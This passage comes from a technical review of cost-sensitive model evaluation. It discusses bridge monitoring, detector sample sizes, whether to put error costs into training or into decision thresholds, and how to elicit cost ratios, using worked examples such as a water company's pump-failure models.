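Their score for failure probability also has an unfortunate bias. It is

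1 − |log P(reference) − log P(model)| ÷ the larger of |log P(reference)| and |log P(model)|

Suppose the reference failure probability is 1 in 1,000. A model that estimates 1 in 10,000 scores 0.75, while one that estimates 1 in 100 scores 0.67. The score therefore penalises overstating the danger more than understating it by the same factor, although understating it is usually the more serious error.

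### What monitoring is worth

Utilities can also show whether sensors are worth installing. Kamariotis and colleagues simulated 1,000 possible 50-year lives of a two-span bridge threatened by scour, the washing away of the ground around its foundations. They set the cost of a collapse at €50 million, a repair at €600,000 and an inspection at €20,000. They defined the value of monitoring as the expected lifetime cost with inspections alone minus the expected lifetime cost with both inspections and sensors.

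| Situation | Value of monitoring |
|---|---|
| The owner knows when a flood or other shock has occurred | €111,000 |
| The same, with a stricter safety limit for repairs | €77,000 |
| Shocks go unnoticed without sensors | €142,000 |
| After a known shock, sensors help decide whether the bridge can stay open | €1,340,000 |

In the last case, an owner without sensors closes the bridge for a week after every shock, at €150,000 a day. The simulation has one shock every 25 years on average, so these closures would cost about €1.3 million over the bridge's life after discounting. Sensors must have avoided roughly nine in ten closures. Nearly all of the benefit came from avoiding unnecessary closures, which an evaluation that counted only missed damage would have left out.

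The simulation also used one threshold for two decisions. The operator closed the bridge at an estimated failure rate of 0.05%, a limit chosen for ordering inspections, which are far cheaper than closures. A week's closure costs €1.05 million, so it pays for itself only if it removes at least a 2% chance of a €50 million collapse. The values in the table are upper limits because they exclude the price of the sensors and assume that the sensors never fail and that the owner trusts them completely.

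In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) use expected cost to set the alarm threshold itself. Keeping a bridge open risks a collapse, with the costs of deaths, rebuilding, detours and delays. Closing it nearly removes that risk but makes the detours and delays certain. Their method simulates how the damage might develop, finds the threshold with the lowest expected cost, and repeats the calculation as new readings arrive.

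Li and colleagues tried their method on a steel bascule bridge in Sweden, where inspectors had confirmed a partial crack in a truss member. For the two gauges nearest the crack, the best threshold for a warning was a failure probability of about 0.06%. With a forecast covering a few days to a month, the method would not have issued a warning when the crack was found. A conventional test would count that as a miss, but Li and colleagues argue that the damage had not yet made a closure worthwhile. When they increased the cost of a collapse relative to that of a closure, the threshold fell and the warning came earlier.

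The argument is reasonable for a closure, but the model has only two actions, keeping the bridge open and closing it. A manager who knew about the crack could also have sent a repair crew. The test was retrospective, since each decision used the five sets of readings that followed it. It also covered only one crack, which is too few to show how often the method would miss dangerous damage.

### How many damaged structures a test needs

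Any calculation of expected cost depends on how often a detector misses damage, and there are seldom enough damaged structures to measure this well. Suppose engineers test two detectors on 50 damaged structures each, and the true miss rates are 10% and 20%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

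A true difference of 10 points could easily go undetected in such a test. With 400 structures each, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the difference would be clear.

Testing both detectors on the same 50 structures helps, but not enough. Suppose one detector misses five and the other misses the same five and five more. The detectors then differ on only five structures, and if they were equally good, all five differences would favor the same detector by chance one time in 16.

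A detector that misses nothing in a small test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is 5.8%, it has a 5% chance of detecting the damage in all of 50 damaged structures. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, engineers would need to test the detector on 299 damaged structures without a miss.

Taking more readings from the same structure adds much less information than the number of readings suggests. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) explains that cracks of the same length can give very different signals, and that repeated readings of one crack are not independent. If 20 cracks give 100 readings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between readings of the same crack, the 2,000 readings carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. All 457 readings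 of damage in the Z24 data come from a single bridge, and repeating the analysis 1,000 times adds no data from other bridges.

A US military handbook cited by Xia and colleagues recommends that a study of inspection methods include at least 40 targets, such as cracks or drilled holes. Using 160 cracks instead of 40 would roughly halve the gap between the estimated probability of detection and its lower confidence bound.

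### A relevant score or a stable one

Multiplying the misses by r also multiplies their chance variation, so a cost-weighted score is noisier than accuracy, which depends mostly on the many readings from healthy structures. Suppose engineers test three detectors on 50 independent damaged cases and 10,000 healthy ones, with r = 50. The table shows the average result for each detector.

| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost |
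|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 600 |
| 2 | 5 | 200 | 205 | 450 |
| 3 | 12 | 150 | 162 | 750 |

Detector 1 has lower rates of both missed damage and false alarms than detector 3. If the detectors' errors are independent, an engineer who compares accuracy will choose detector 1 in more than 99% of tests. An engineer who compares measured cost will choose it in only about 77%, because chance differences in a few misses can outweigh all the other results. This is an argument for comparing accuracy when the candidates differ mainly in skill.

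Comparing accuracy fails when one detector misses less damage but raises more false alarms than the other. Detector 2 costs 150 units less than detector 1, but an engineer who compares accuracy will almost always choose detector 1. Comparing measured cost leads to the right choice about 80% of the time. In tests with 400 damaged cases, reweighted to the same prevalence, it would lead to the right choice about 98% or 99% of the time for both pairs.

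An engineer with only 50 damaged cases can still use accuracy, or better, the false alarm rate, to rule out a detector that scores worse than another and misses at least as many damaged cases. For the remaining detectors, it makes sense to report the cost of their mistakes with a margin of error. If the margin is too wide to separate two detectors, the result is a tie, and more data on damage would be more useful than a more precise accuracy figure.

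### Getting more from few damaged structures

Using the strength of each signal, not just whether it raised an alarm, can reduce the noise. Xia and colleagues describe the standard method, which fits a line relating signal to crack length and calculates the probability that a crack of a given length gives a signal above the threshold. If the signals from cracks of one size follow a normal distribution, estimating a 10% miss rate from their mean and spread is as precise as counting misses among 1.6 times as many cracks. For a 1% miss rate, counting would need 3.8 times as many cracks. The gain depends on the assumed distribution being right for the weakest signals, where there are the fewest data to check it.

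For fixed sensors, Xia and colleagues offer two ways to handle repeated readings. The simpler one keeps only the crack length at which each sensor first detected the damage. The other uses all the readings and fits a separate line for each crack, but needs more assumptions. They also warn that engineers can compare detectors' sensitivity only at equal false alarm rates.

Scoring a classifier's full probabilities has a similar benefit. At a threshold of 50%, a damaged bridge counts as a miss whether the classifier gives it a 45% or a 1% probability of damage, but log loss penalizes the 1% prediction more. The evaluator should limit log loss to the thresholds that the owner might use, as with the bounded scores for breast cancer prevention.

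Researchers can simulate any number of damaged structures, but a detector that does well on them may only have learned how the simulator represents damage. Kamariotis and colleagues used the same bridge model to generate the readings and to interpret them, and acknowledge that errors in the model would affect the result on a real bridge. In the corrosion experiment, for example, the steel thinned unevenly, while the simpler models assumed even thinning. Simulated cases can rule out a detector that misses even idealised damage, but they are weak evidence that a detector will rarely miss damage in service.

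Pooling data from sufficiently similar structures adds examples of real damage. In their population study, Hughes and colleagues tested this idea on 20 simulated chains of masses and springs, where damage halved the stiffness of one spring. They aligned the healthy readings from each pair of structures and used the damage data from one to classify the other. Pooling helped when the similarity of the two structures exceeded 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but was likely to do harm below that.

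That limit depends on a weak baseline. The researchers assumed that, without pooling, correct predictions, false positives and false negatives would be equally common, which gives a utility of −3,667 for 200 readings. Half of their simulated readings came from damaged structures, so predicting damage in the same spring every time would give −1,850. Pooling would need a similarity above 0.76 to beat that rule.

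Engineers can also run stress tests under conditions they choose in advance, such as a cold spell, a broken sensor or a crack in the place where it is hardest to detect. In practice, frost stiffened the Z24's deck and raised its natural frequencies, and two of the 16 strain gauges on the Swedish bridge gave anomalous data. Choosing cases by their conditions also avoids the bias of scoring only extreme outcomes.

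A stress test can reveal a dangerous weakness with very few cases. In the active-learning study, the Gaussian mixture model was overconfident about readings unlike its training data, while the relevance vector machines were uncertain about them, and that uncertainty would prompt an inspection. A handful of such readings would expose this difference, although it might barely affect an average score. To calculate an expected cost from this result, the owner still has to estimate how often such readings will occur.

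## Whether costs belong in training, in the decision rule or in the evaluation

A user who knows the cost ratio r can apply it in the loss that trains the model, in the rule that turns predictions into actions, or in the score that compares finished models. Weighting the loss and adjusting the decision rule are alternative ways to reach the same decisions, and scoring by cost is useful with either.

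### How each step works

To build the costs into training, an engineer multiplies the log loss on every event by r and leaves the loss on non-events alone. If a case has a true probability q of being an event, the output with the lowest expected loss is then

p = r × q ÷ (r × q + 1 − q)

With r = 19, a true probability of 5% becomes an output of 50%, so the usual 50% threshold raises the alarm at the right point. Duplicating events or discarding non-events in the training data has much the same effect.

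An engineer can put the costs in the decision rule by training the model without cost weights, checking that it is calibrated, and raising an alarm when the predicted probability exceeds 1/(1 + r). For numerical forecasts, the equivalent choice is between training on pinball loss and shifting an ordinary forecast afterwards.

To score finished models by cost, the evaluator runs each model at its own threshold on cases that model has not seen, then calculates r × misses + false alarms.

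In theory, weighted training and a lower threshold give identical decisions, because p exceeds 50% exactly when q exceeds 1/(1 + r). Combining them would count the costs twice. An engineer who weights events by 19 and also lowers the threshold to 5% will raise alarms whenever the true probability exceeds about 0.3%, as if r were 361.

### Elkan's argument for adjusting afterwards

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) showed how to rebalance training data to suit a cost ratio r, but advised against relying on rebalancing. For a model with a 50% threshold, the engineer multiplies the number of non-events by t/(1 − t), where t is the best threshold given the costs. This factor equals 1/r, so with r = 19 the engineer keeps one non-event in 19.

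Elkan argued that rebalancing the training data has little effect on two common types of model, one of which is the Bayesian classifier. This classifier builds separate descriptions of events and non-events, then combines them with an estimate of how common events are. Rebalancing changes only that estimate, which the engineer could just as well correct after training.

A decision tree repeatedly splits the data into more uniform groups. Elkan proved that one splitting rule picks the same splits whatever the mix of cases, and expected the mix to have only a slight effect on other rules. Pruning, which removes branches that seem unhelpful, does depend on the mix. When events are rare, a tree-building program called C4.5 often prunes the tree until it never predicts an event.

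Elkan therefore recommended training on the data as they are, leaving decision trees unpruned, and using the predicted probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For models that rank cases well but are overconfident, Elkan advised finding the threshold by experiment, as the scikit-learn developers did with the German credit data.

*Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix on data from one field. All three methods produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, so they offered the same trade-offs between misses and false alarms. A practical advantage of moving the threshold is that one model can serve users with different costs.

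### Weighted training on X-rays and photographs

Neural networks respond more to weights than the models in Elkan's examples do, because the weights affect every step of training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps by training a network to classify 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one condition or none. In one set of runs, they weighted the log loss on pneumonia 99 times as heavily as the loss on any other class. In another, they trained without weights and converted the outputs afterwards, using a multi-class version of the formula above.

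They repeated the experiment with other conditions and with two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they weighted the class hardest to recognise. The table gives averages over five training runs. Weighted loss is log loss with the chosen weights, and lower is better. Classification utility weights each correct answer by its class, and higher is better.

| Class with the extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
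|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| X-ray classes weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

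Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every row, even though weighted training directly optimizes that loss. For pneumonia, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss (0.755) than the best weighted run (0.796). The two sets of runs overlapped only for infiltration.

The gains in utility were smaller. Utility did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration and hardly changed for cats, so many of the better probabilities led to the same diagnosis or label. The 5.8% gain for pneumonia also depends on few patients. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, and the same share of the test set would be roughly 55 images.

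A team that leaves cost weights out of training has to put them into the decision rule. When Autor and colleagues trained without weights and did not adjust the pneumonia predictions afterwards, the results were clearly worse than with weighted training, on both weighted loss and utility.

The advantage may also be small for ordinary yes-or-no decisions. In an earlier study that distinguished pneumonia from everything else, three of the same researchers found a statistically significant but economically small effect. Autor and colleagues suggest that the problem grows with the number of classes.

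### Why weighting might make a model learn less

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two effects of a loss function. It determines which output is best given what the model has learned, and it determines how far the loss falls when the model separates patients better, which they call the incentive to learn. Weighting corrects the output but can weaken this incentive.

With two classes and a weight of 99 on the positive class, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for a patient with a 50% risk. Telling these patients apart therefore barely changes the output or the loss. Training adjusts the model in small steps that reduce the loss, so the difference between these patients has little effect on it.

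The effect depends on the patients' risk. Compared with its value near zero risk, the relative benefit of separating patients of similar risk is about 2 times smaller at a risk of 1%, 11 times smaller at 10% and 50 times smaller at 50%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities. Most patients in this dataset had a low risk of pneumonia, so the explanation is less clear-cut than the 10% and 50% example suggests.

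It also can't be a complete explanation. The adjustment only adds a constant to the network's raw output for each class, so weighted training could have produced the same predictions. If weighted training had fully minimised the weighted loss on the training data, it could not have done worse than the adjustment on those data. Its disadvantage must come from incomplete training or poorer performance on new images.

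Chance variation in the training data could cause the latter. About 190 pneumonia images, each with a weight of 99, have a large influence on the result. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only about 3,500 images, compared with the 64,000 used for training. Autor and colleagues doubt this kind of explanation because weighted training beat unadjusted predictions. But unadjusted predictions are bound to do badly on a weighted loss, however well the model has learned, so that comparison doesn't rule it out.

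### When a model cannot fit everything

The case for putting costs into training is strongest when the model is too simple for the data. Such a model has to be wrong on some inputs, and the training loss determines which ones.

Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway, which always takes 20 minutes, and a back road, which gets slower in the rain. Four levels of rain are equally common, and the driver uses a straight line to predict the back road's time from the level of rain.

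| Level of rain | Actual time (minutes) | Line with the smallest squared error | Line trained for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13.6 | 15 |
| 1 | 24 | 19.2 | 25 |
| 2 | 26 | 24.8 | 35 |
| 3 | 28 | 30.4 | 45 |

The least-squares line has an average squared error of 10.8, against 99 for the line trained for the decision. But at rain level 1, a driver using the least-squares line would take the back road, which is 4 minutes slower than the motorway. With the line trained for the decision, the driver takes the faster route every time.

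Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed a general way to train models like this. Their loss, the SPO loss, is the regret from acting on a prediction:

SPO loss = actual cost of the decision based on the prediction − actual cost of the best decision

This loss is hard to train on because it changes only when a different decision starts to look best. If the predicted time for the back road falls from 45 to 30 minutes, the driver still takes the motorway and the loss stays the same. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+, which is never lower than the SPO loss and responds to smaller changes in the prediction. They proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises the SPO loss if the probabilities are fully known and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean.

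In their shortest-route experiments, the advantage of SPO+ over ordinary training generally grew as the linear model fit the true costs less well. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ even beat a random forest.

Predictions from such a model may be useless for anything else. The line in the example predicts 45 minutes for a journey that takes 28, which would mislead someone planning when to leave. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the decision loss with squared error to avoid such predictions. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines the two at each training step, partly to make training more stable.

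Adjusting the decision rule after training would also have solved the driver's problem. The driver could keep the least-squares line and take the back road only when its predicted time is below 16 minutes. This fails if the model ranks cases in the wrong order, which can easily happen with many inputs. It is also hard to apply when one decision depends on many predictions, such as choosing a route through hundreds of streets.

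### Comparisons with ordinary training

If the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data, ordinary training is better than training for the decision. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves this for a broad class of problems, and for the whole distribution of regret as well as its average. Liu explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) that training for the decision discards information. The driver makes the same choice whether the back road takes 21 minutes or 40, but the difference between those times helps to estimate the effect of rain.

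Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) show in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that training for the decision reduces the two largest components of regret when the model is sufficiently misspecified, but ordinary training can be better when the model is nearly right.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that when the model's error is severe relative to the noise in the data, training for the decision beats ordinary training, but choosing whichever decision would have worked best on past data beats both.

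*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) compares methods experimentally on transport problems. All the methods used linear predictions, and the researchers made the true costs progressively less linear. Least squares deteriorated most. When costs were nonlinear, the best decisions came from a model trained for the exact decision rule in use, a cautious rule that guarded against prediction errors. Its predictions were less accurate than those of a model trained for a simpler decision and then used with the cautious rule.

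Predicting the wrong quantity can cause a similar problem. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) examines models that predict averages separately before choosing an action. Suppose price and sales are either both 1 or both 3, with equal probability. Each averages 2, which suggests revenue of 4, but revenue is either 1 or 9, so it averages 5. The paper constructs cases in which separate training is arbitrarily worse, and others in which it is optimal.

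### Lease cars: a test of both remedies

Many of these comparisons are between training for the decision and ordinary training with no adjustment. Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017) also tested a simple adjustment in *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*, which forecasts the resale values of 150,000 lease cars from a German manufacturer. Overestimating the resale value is the costlier error because the leasing company then charges too little.

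They let costs grow with the square of the error and varied how much more an over-forecast cost than an under-forecast. One remedy reduced every forecast by the same percentage, which they chose on separate data. Another was to train or combine models using unequal costs. The table shows the resulting costs on the 30% of cars kept for testing.

| Model | Where the costs enter | Cost if over-forecasts cost twice as much | Cost if they cost ten times as much |
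|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Nowhere | 67.0 | 55.1 |
| Best linear model | Markdown afterwards | 57.9 | 25.4 |
| Linear quantile regression | Training | 54.5 | 22.4 |
| Best nonlinear model | Markdown afterwards | 46.5 | 22.1 |
| Quantile neural network | Training | 47.1 | 20.0 |
| Combination of models | Nowhere | 44.6 | 34.8 |
| Combination of models | Markdown afterwards | 41.4 | 20.2 |
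| Combination including cost-trained models | Training and selection | 41.0 | 19.7 |

For the model combinations, the markdown alone cut costs by 7% at the lower ratio and 42% at the higher one. Building the costs into the models and their selection saved only another 1% to 3%. Training on unequal costs helped the linear models more, as the theory predicts for models that fit poorly. Among single nonlinear models, the markdown did better at mild cost ratios, but cost-based training did better at severe ones.

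A uniform markdown, like the constant that Granger suggested adding to forecasts, does not adjust for differences in uncertainty. Using a quantile from each car's predicted distribution instead might have closed more of the gap.

The study also shows that the order of the steps matters. When Dress and colleagues used unequal costs to select from ordinary models and did not mark down the forecasts, the combination's cost was 22.9 at the higher ratio. When they selected by squared error and marked down the forecasts afterwards, the cost was 20.2. Selection by cost probably favoured models that happened to forecast low over more precise ones that needed a markdown.

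### Costs that arise only through the decision

Some costs depend on the action taken, so no fixed weight on forecast errors can represent them. A trader pays fees only when a forecast leads to a trade. Suppose a trade costs 0.05% and the expected gain before fees is 0.04%. An accurate forecast leads to no trade, but an overconfident forecast of 0.08% leads to a trade that loses 0.01% on average.

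*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) uses minute-by-minute data on US share-index futures to compare uncalibrated forecasts with forecasts corrected in two ways after training. One correction was ordinary calibration, and the other gave more weight to errors that would change the trade or make it more expensive. Every version used the same trading rule, which already took account of fees, the effect of large trades on prices, and limits on trading.

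Over 8,025 decisions, the weighted correction reduced the average loss by more than 30% and the amount traded by about 20%. The reported differences imply that ordinary calibration achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in loss. However, it gave most of the improvement on one futures contract but only about an eighth on the other.

All three versions lost money, so not trading would have been better than using any of them. The data cover only December 2025. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the forecasts ran into trading limits, reporting a fall from 16.0% to 5.1% in one place and from 10.9% to 0.2% in another. The results support correcting overconfident forecasts before acting on them, but they are weak evidence that the correction needs special weights.

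### When to use each approach

For a flexible model with enough data, training without cost weights and then adjusting the decision rule is the better starting point. The X-ray and photograph results support this approach, which also lets the user change the costs without retraining. Either the model's probabilities must be reliable around the threshold, or the engineer must choose the threshold on separate data.

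Training a model for the decision has better support when the model must remain simple or when one action depends on many predictions. A practical example is the grid experiment in Milan, where larger forecast errors went with lower operating costs. The breast-cancer model trained for a 2% threshold also did well within its intended range. But changing the training loss can backfire, as the bias penalty did for three of the four California load models. A team should adopt this approach only if it does better on new data than an ordinary model with an adjusted decision rule.

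Cost is the right basis for comparing models whichever method the team prefers, provided each model uses its own best threshold, quantile or markdown. Fees, capacity limits and other costs that depend on the action belong in the decision rule, even if the team also trains the model for the decision.

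## Writing down the costs of errors before comparing models

Comparing models by cost requires stating the costs, ideally before anyone knows which model they would favour. Suppose models A and B from the worked example predict which of a water company's pumps will fail in the coming week. An alarm sends a technician to the pump. Each of the 10,000 test cases is one pump in one week, and 100 of them ended in a failure. The table shows made-up figures that the company might write down before looking at any results.

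| Step | Entry for the pumps | What the step prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision and its alternatives | Visit the pump this week, or leave it until its yearly service | Rewarding distinctions that don't affect the decision, such as which part will fail |
| List the errors by direction, size, timing and affected group | Unnecessary visits and missed failures, with separate totals for large pumps and for pumps that supply hospitals. An alarm less than a day before a failure counts as a miss | An average that hides the few expensive errors |
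| Say who bears each cost | The company pays for visits, repairs and compensation. Households and hospitals go without water | Leaving out costs that never appear in the company's accounts |
| Set a range for the cost ratio r | An unnecessary visit costs €500. A missed failure costs €10,000 to €40,000 more than one caught in time, so r is between 20 and 80 | Arguing over a precise figure that may not matter |
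| Derive the score | r × misses + false alarms, at both ends of the range | Adopting the ratio built into accuracy or F1 by accident |
| Add limits | No model may miss more than 20% of failures | Accepting a serious harm in return for many small savings |
| Fix the number of costly cases and the selection rule | At least 100 failures in the test. The model with the lowest cost at both ends wins. If there is none, the company picks the model with the smallest worst-case regret | Mistaking luck for skill, or changing the rule to suit a favourite |
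| Set a review date | In a year, or sooner if repair costs change by a quarter | Using a ratio after the costs behind it have changed |

The decision comes first because the alternatives affect the ratio. If the company could check a pump remotely for €50, as reliably as a technician on site, a false alarm would cost a tenth as much and r would be between 200 and 800. A team that thinks of the remote check only after choosing a model has compared the models using the wrong ratio.

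*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a similar process for metrics of any kind, including those for schools and employees. Designers first work out who will use the metric and whom it will affect. They then identify the goals, note what the available measurements leave out and imagine how the metric might fail. Finally, they set a date for reviewing it and list events that would call for an earlier review. Manheim says the effort should match the importance of the metric, so a company choosing a model for a minor decision might fill in the table in an hour.

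### Using a range for the cost ratio

With r = 20, the company should send a technician when the probability of failure is above 1/21, or 4.8%. With r = 80, the threshold is 1/81, or 1.2%. The next table gives the costs at both ends of the range and adds a candidate, model C.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Cost at r = 20 | Cost at r = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 1,220 | 4,820 |
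| Model B | 10 | 300 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Model C | 5 | 500 | 600 | 900 |
| Visit no pumps | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Visit every pump every week | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Model B costs less than model A throughout the range, because the two tie at r = 5.6, which is outside it. The company can therefore choose between them without deciding whether a missed failure costs €10,000 or €40,000. If the suppliers provide probabilities, the company should rerun both models with thresholds between 1.2% and 4.8% before choosing, because A's threshold may be too high.

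The choice between B and C is harder because their tie falls inside the range:

10r + 300 = 5r + 500, so r = 40

At €500 a visit, this corresponds to a cost of €20,000 per missed failure. The company should first ask whether a missed failure costs more or less than that, which is easier to answer than exactly how much it costs. If nobody can tell, the company has to use the selection rule. Choosing C wastes 100 units if r is 20, while choosing B wastes 200 if r is 80, so under the rule in the first table the company should choose C.

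If the company averages over the range, the answer still depends on what it averages. If every ratio from 20 to 80 gets equal weight, the average is 50 and C is cheaper, at 750 units against 800. If every threshold from 1.2% to 4.8% gets equal weight, as in the bounded Brier score, the average is 3.0%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 32, and B is cheaper. The company should therefore choose the averaging method before it sees the results.

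The company should also check whether the test includes enough failures to tell the models apart. About 30 failures give an 80% chance of a statistically clear difference between A and B at r = 20, but the same chance for B and C at r = 80 requires at least 600. With 100 failures, B and C are close to a tie, and the company could reasonably pick whichever suits its technicians' workload.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, answer the common objection that nobody knows the costs by arguing that even approximate costs are more informative than assuming all errors cost the same. This is usually right when the costs are very unequal, but a bad guess can be worse than assuming equal costs. If the true ratio were 3, assuming equal costs would correctly lead the company to choose model A, at 200 units. Guessing a ratio of 20 would lead it to choose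 model B, at 330. A range wide enough to reflect what people don't know would include the ratio at which the models tie, which would show that the choice was uncertain.

Disputed costs need not prevent a choice. If the company's accountants put r at 20 and a residents' group puts it at 80, both should prefer B to A. If they put it at 3 and 30, the accountants should prefer A and the residents B, and the disagreement is about whose losses count. Manheim warns that a compromise metric may be incoherent if it doesn't address such a conflict, and that using one is often worse than doing nothing. The company should record both ratios and let whoever is accountable for the water supply choose openly between them.

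### How to estimate the ratio, and how each method errs

Past incidents provide real costs, but a single event can dominate the average. Suppose the company missed 20 failures in five years. Nineteen cost €2,000 each, and one flooded a hospital basement at a cost of €400,000. The average is €21,900, which makes r about 44. Without the flood, r would be 4 and model A would be the better choice. A company will probably set the ratio too low if it hasn't had such a flood, and may set it too high if it has just had one. Pooling records with other water companies would help. Records also omit near misses and any damage that nobody reported.

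Market prices are easy to update and hard to dispute. In the fraud-detection work Kang and Mussmann describe, missing a fraudulent transaction costs the amount of the transaction, and a false alarm costs a fixed sum for the investigation. But prices leave out costs to people outside the transaction, as California's electricity prices leave out much of the cost of a blackout. Even the fraud example omits the inconvenience to a customer whose bank blocks a genuine payment.

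Experts may know about harms that have no price but find it hard to put a number on them. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications*, therefore proposes showing people two classifiers at a time and asking which they prefer. Each answer sets a limit on r. For example, preferring model B to model A implies that r is above 5.6.

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried this with ten people and a cancer test. In each of five rounds, a computer showed them four pairs of results at different thresholds and used their answers to halve the range of possible thresholds. The final estimates for each person imply that the worse error was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as the other. All ten participants could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

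The method is imprecise at high ratios. Two participants ended up with a threshold of 3.1%, which corresponds to r = 31. But the search stopped when the remaining range was about 3 percentage points wide, so their thresholds could have been anywhere from 1.6% to 4.7%, which corresponds to r from 63 down to 20. Three others had thresholds of 12.5%, where the same uncertainty only puts r between about 6 and 8. A search that narrowed r instead of the threshold would be more useful for decisions where misses are very harmful.

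Ali and colleagues then asked each person about 15 more random pairs. For nine of the ten people, the estimated ratio predicted more than 85% of the answers. The researchers point out that they had no other method to compare this with, and many pairs may have the same answer at very different ratios. The participants weren't specialists, and five said they had no knowledge of healthcare. They reasonably asked for a description of each error's consequences, because people who imagine different consequences will give different ratios.

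The thresholds at which people already act are another source of estimates for the costs of errors. To find the range of plausible thresholds, Flores and colleagues suggest ruling out any so low that the harm from treatment outweighs any realistic benefit, and any so high that no patient would want that much certainty before acting.

Thresholds observed in practice can reflect things other than costs. If technicians visit pumps they think have at least a 10% chance of failing, their implied cost ratio is 9. But if there are only enough technicians to visit those pumps, the 10% mostly reflects staffing. Their risk estimates may also be wrong. If pumps they rate at 10% actually fail 2% of the time, the ratio implied by their behaviour is 49.

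These methods err in different ways, so it makes sense to use at least two and set a range that covers their answers, unless there is a clear reason to reject one.

### Costs for individual cases

Sometimes the size of an error matters as much as its direction. Kang and Mussmann estimate a separate cost for each case, even where there is no price to go on. For online comments that several people have labelled as toxic or not, the cost of a mistake is the size of

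ln((votes for toxic + 1) ÷ (votes against + 1))

A mistake costs 2.4 if the vote was 10–0 and 0.34 if it was 6–4, so a mistake about a clear case counts about seven times as much as one about a borderline case. A model's score is the total cost of its mistakes divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. One simple model misclassified 5.3% of comments but incurred 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its mistakes were on comments that people had disagreed about.

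The weights can affect a comparison. A larger language model fine-tuned for the task had an error rate of 4.7%, lower than the simple model's, but both models had the same 1.8% share of the possible cost. Someone who accepts these weights might save money by using the simple model.

However, votes measure how obvious a case is, not how much harm a mistake does. People may all agree that a mild insult is toxic but disagree about a veiled threat. The formula also gives the same cost to leaving up a clearly toxic comment and removing a clearly harmless one. A platform that considers one of these mistakes worse still has to choose a cost ratio and apply it to these costs.

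### A weighted score, hard limits or several scores

Once a team has written down the costs of errors, it can add them up in a single score, set limits that every model must meet, or report several scores side by side.

A weighted sum always gives an answer, and anyone can see the weights. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use melanoma detection to compare weighted sums with F-beta, whose setting affects the balance between misses and false alarms in a complicated way. They find weighted sums clearer, though a large number of weights is hard to manage.

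They also object on moral grounds that putting a weight on a missed melanoma assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which some philosophers dispute. But refusing to state a ratio doesn't avoid the trade-off. If models A and B were cancer tests, a hospital that chose A would accept 50 more missed cancers to avoid 280 false alarms. A hospital that chose B would still miss 10 cancers, and it could catch those only by flagging every patient, which would cause 9,600 more false alarms. If it considers that too many, it has accepted that enough false alarms outweigh a missed cancer. False alarms can also injure people by leading to unnecessary surgery.

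The objection has some merit when the trade-off is unlimited. A weighted sum allows any amount of harm if the savings are large enough, and a limit prevents that. The water company's limit of 20% missed failures rules out model A, which misses 60%, however many visits it saves.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a team that keeps its scores separate still makes a value judgement when it sets the limits. If the company chose the model with the fewest false alarms among those that missed at most 10 failures, it would pick model B. If it lowered the limit to 9, it would pick model C, which needs 200 more visits to prevent five more failures. That is 40 visits per extra failure prevented, a trade-off that nobody chose and that would change with the next set of candidates.

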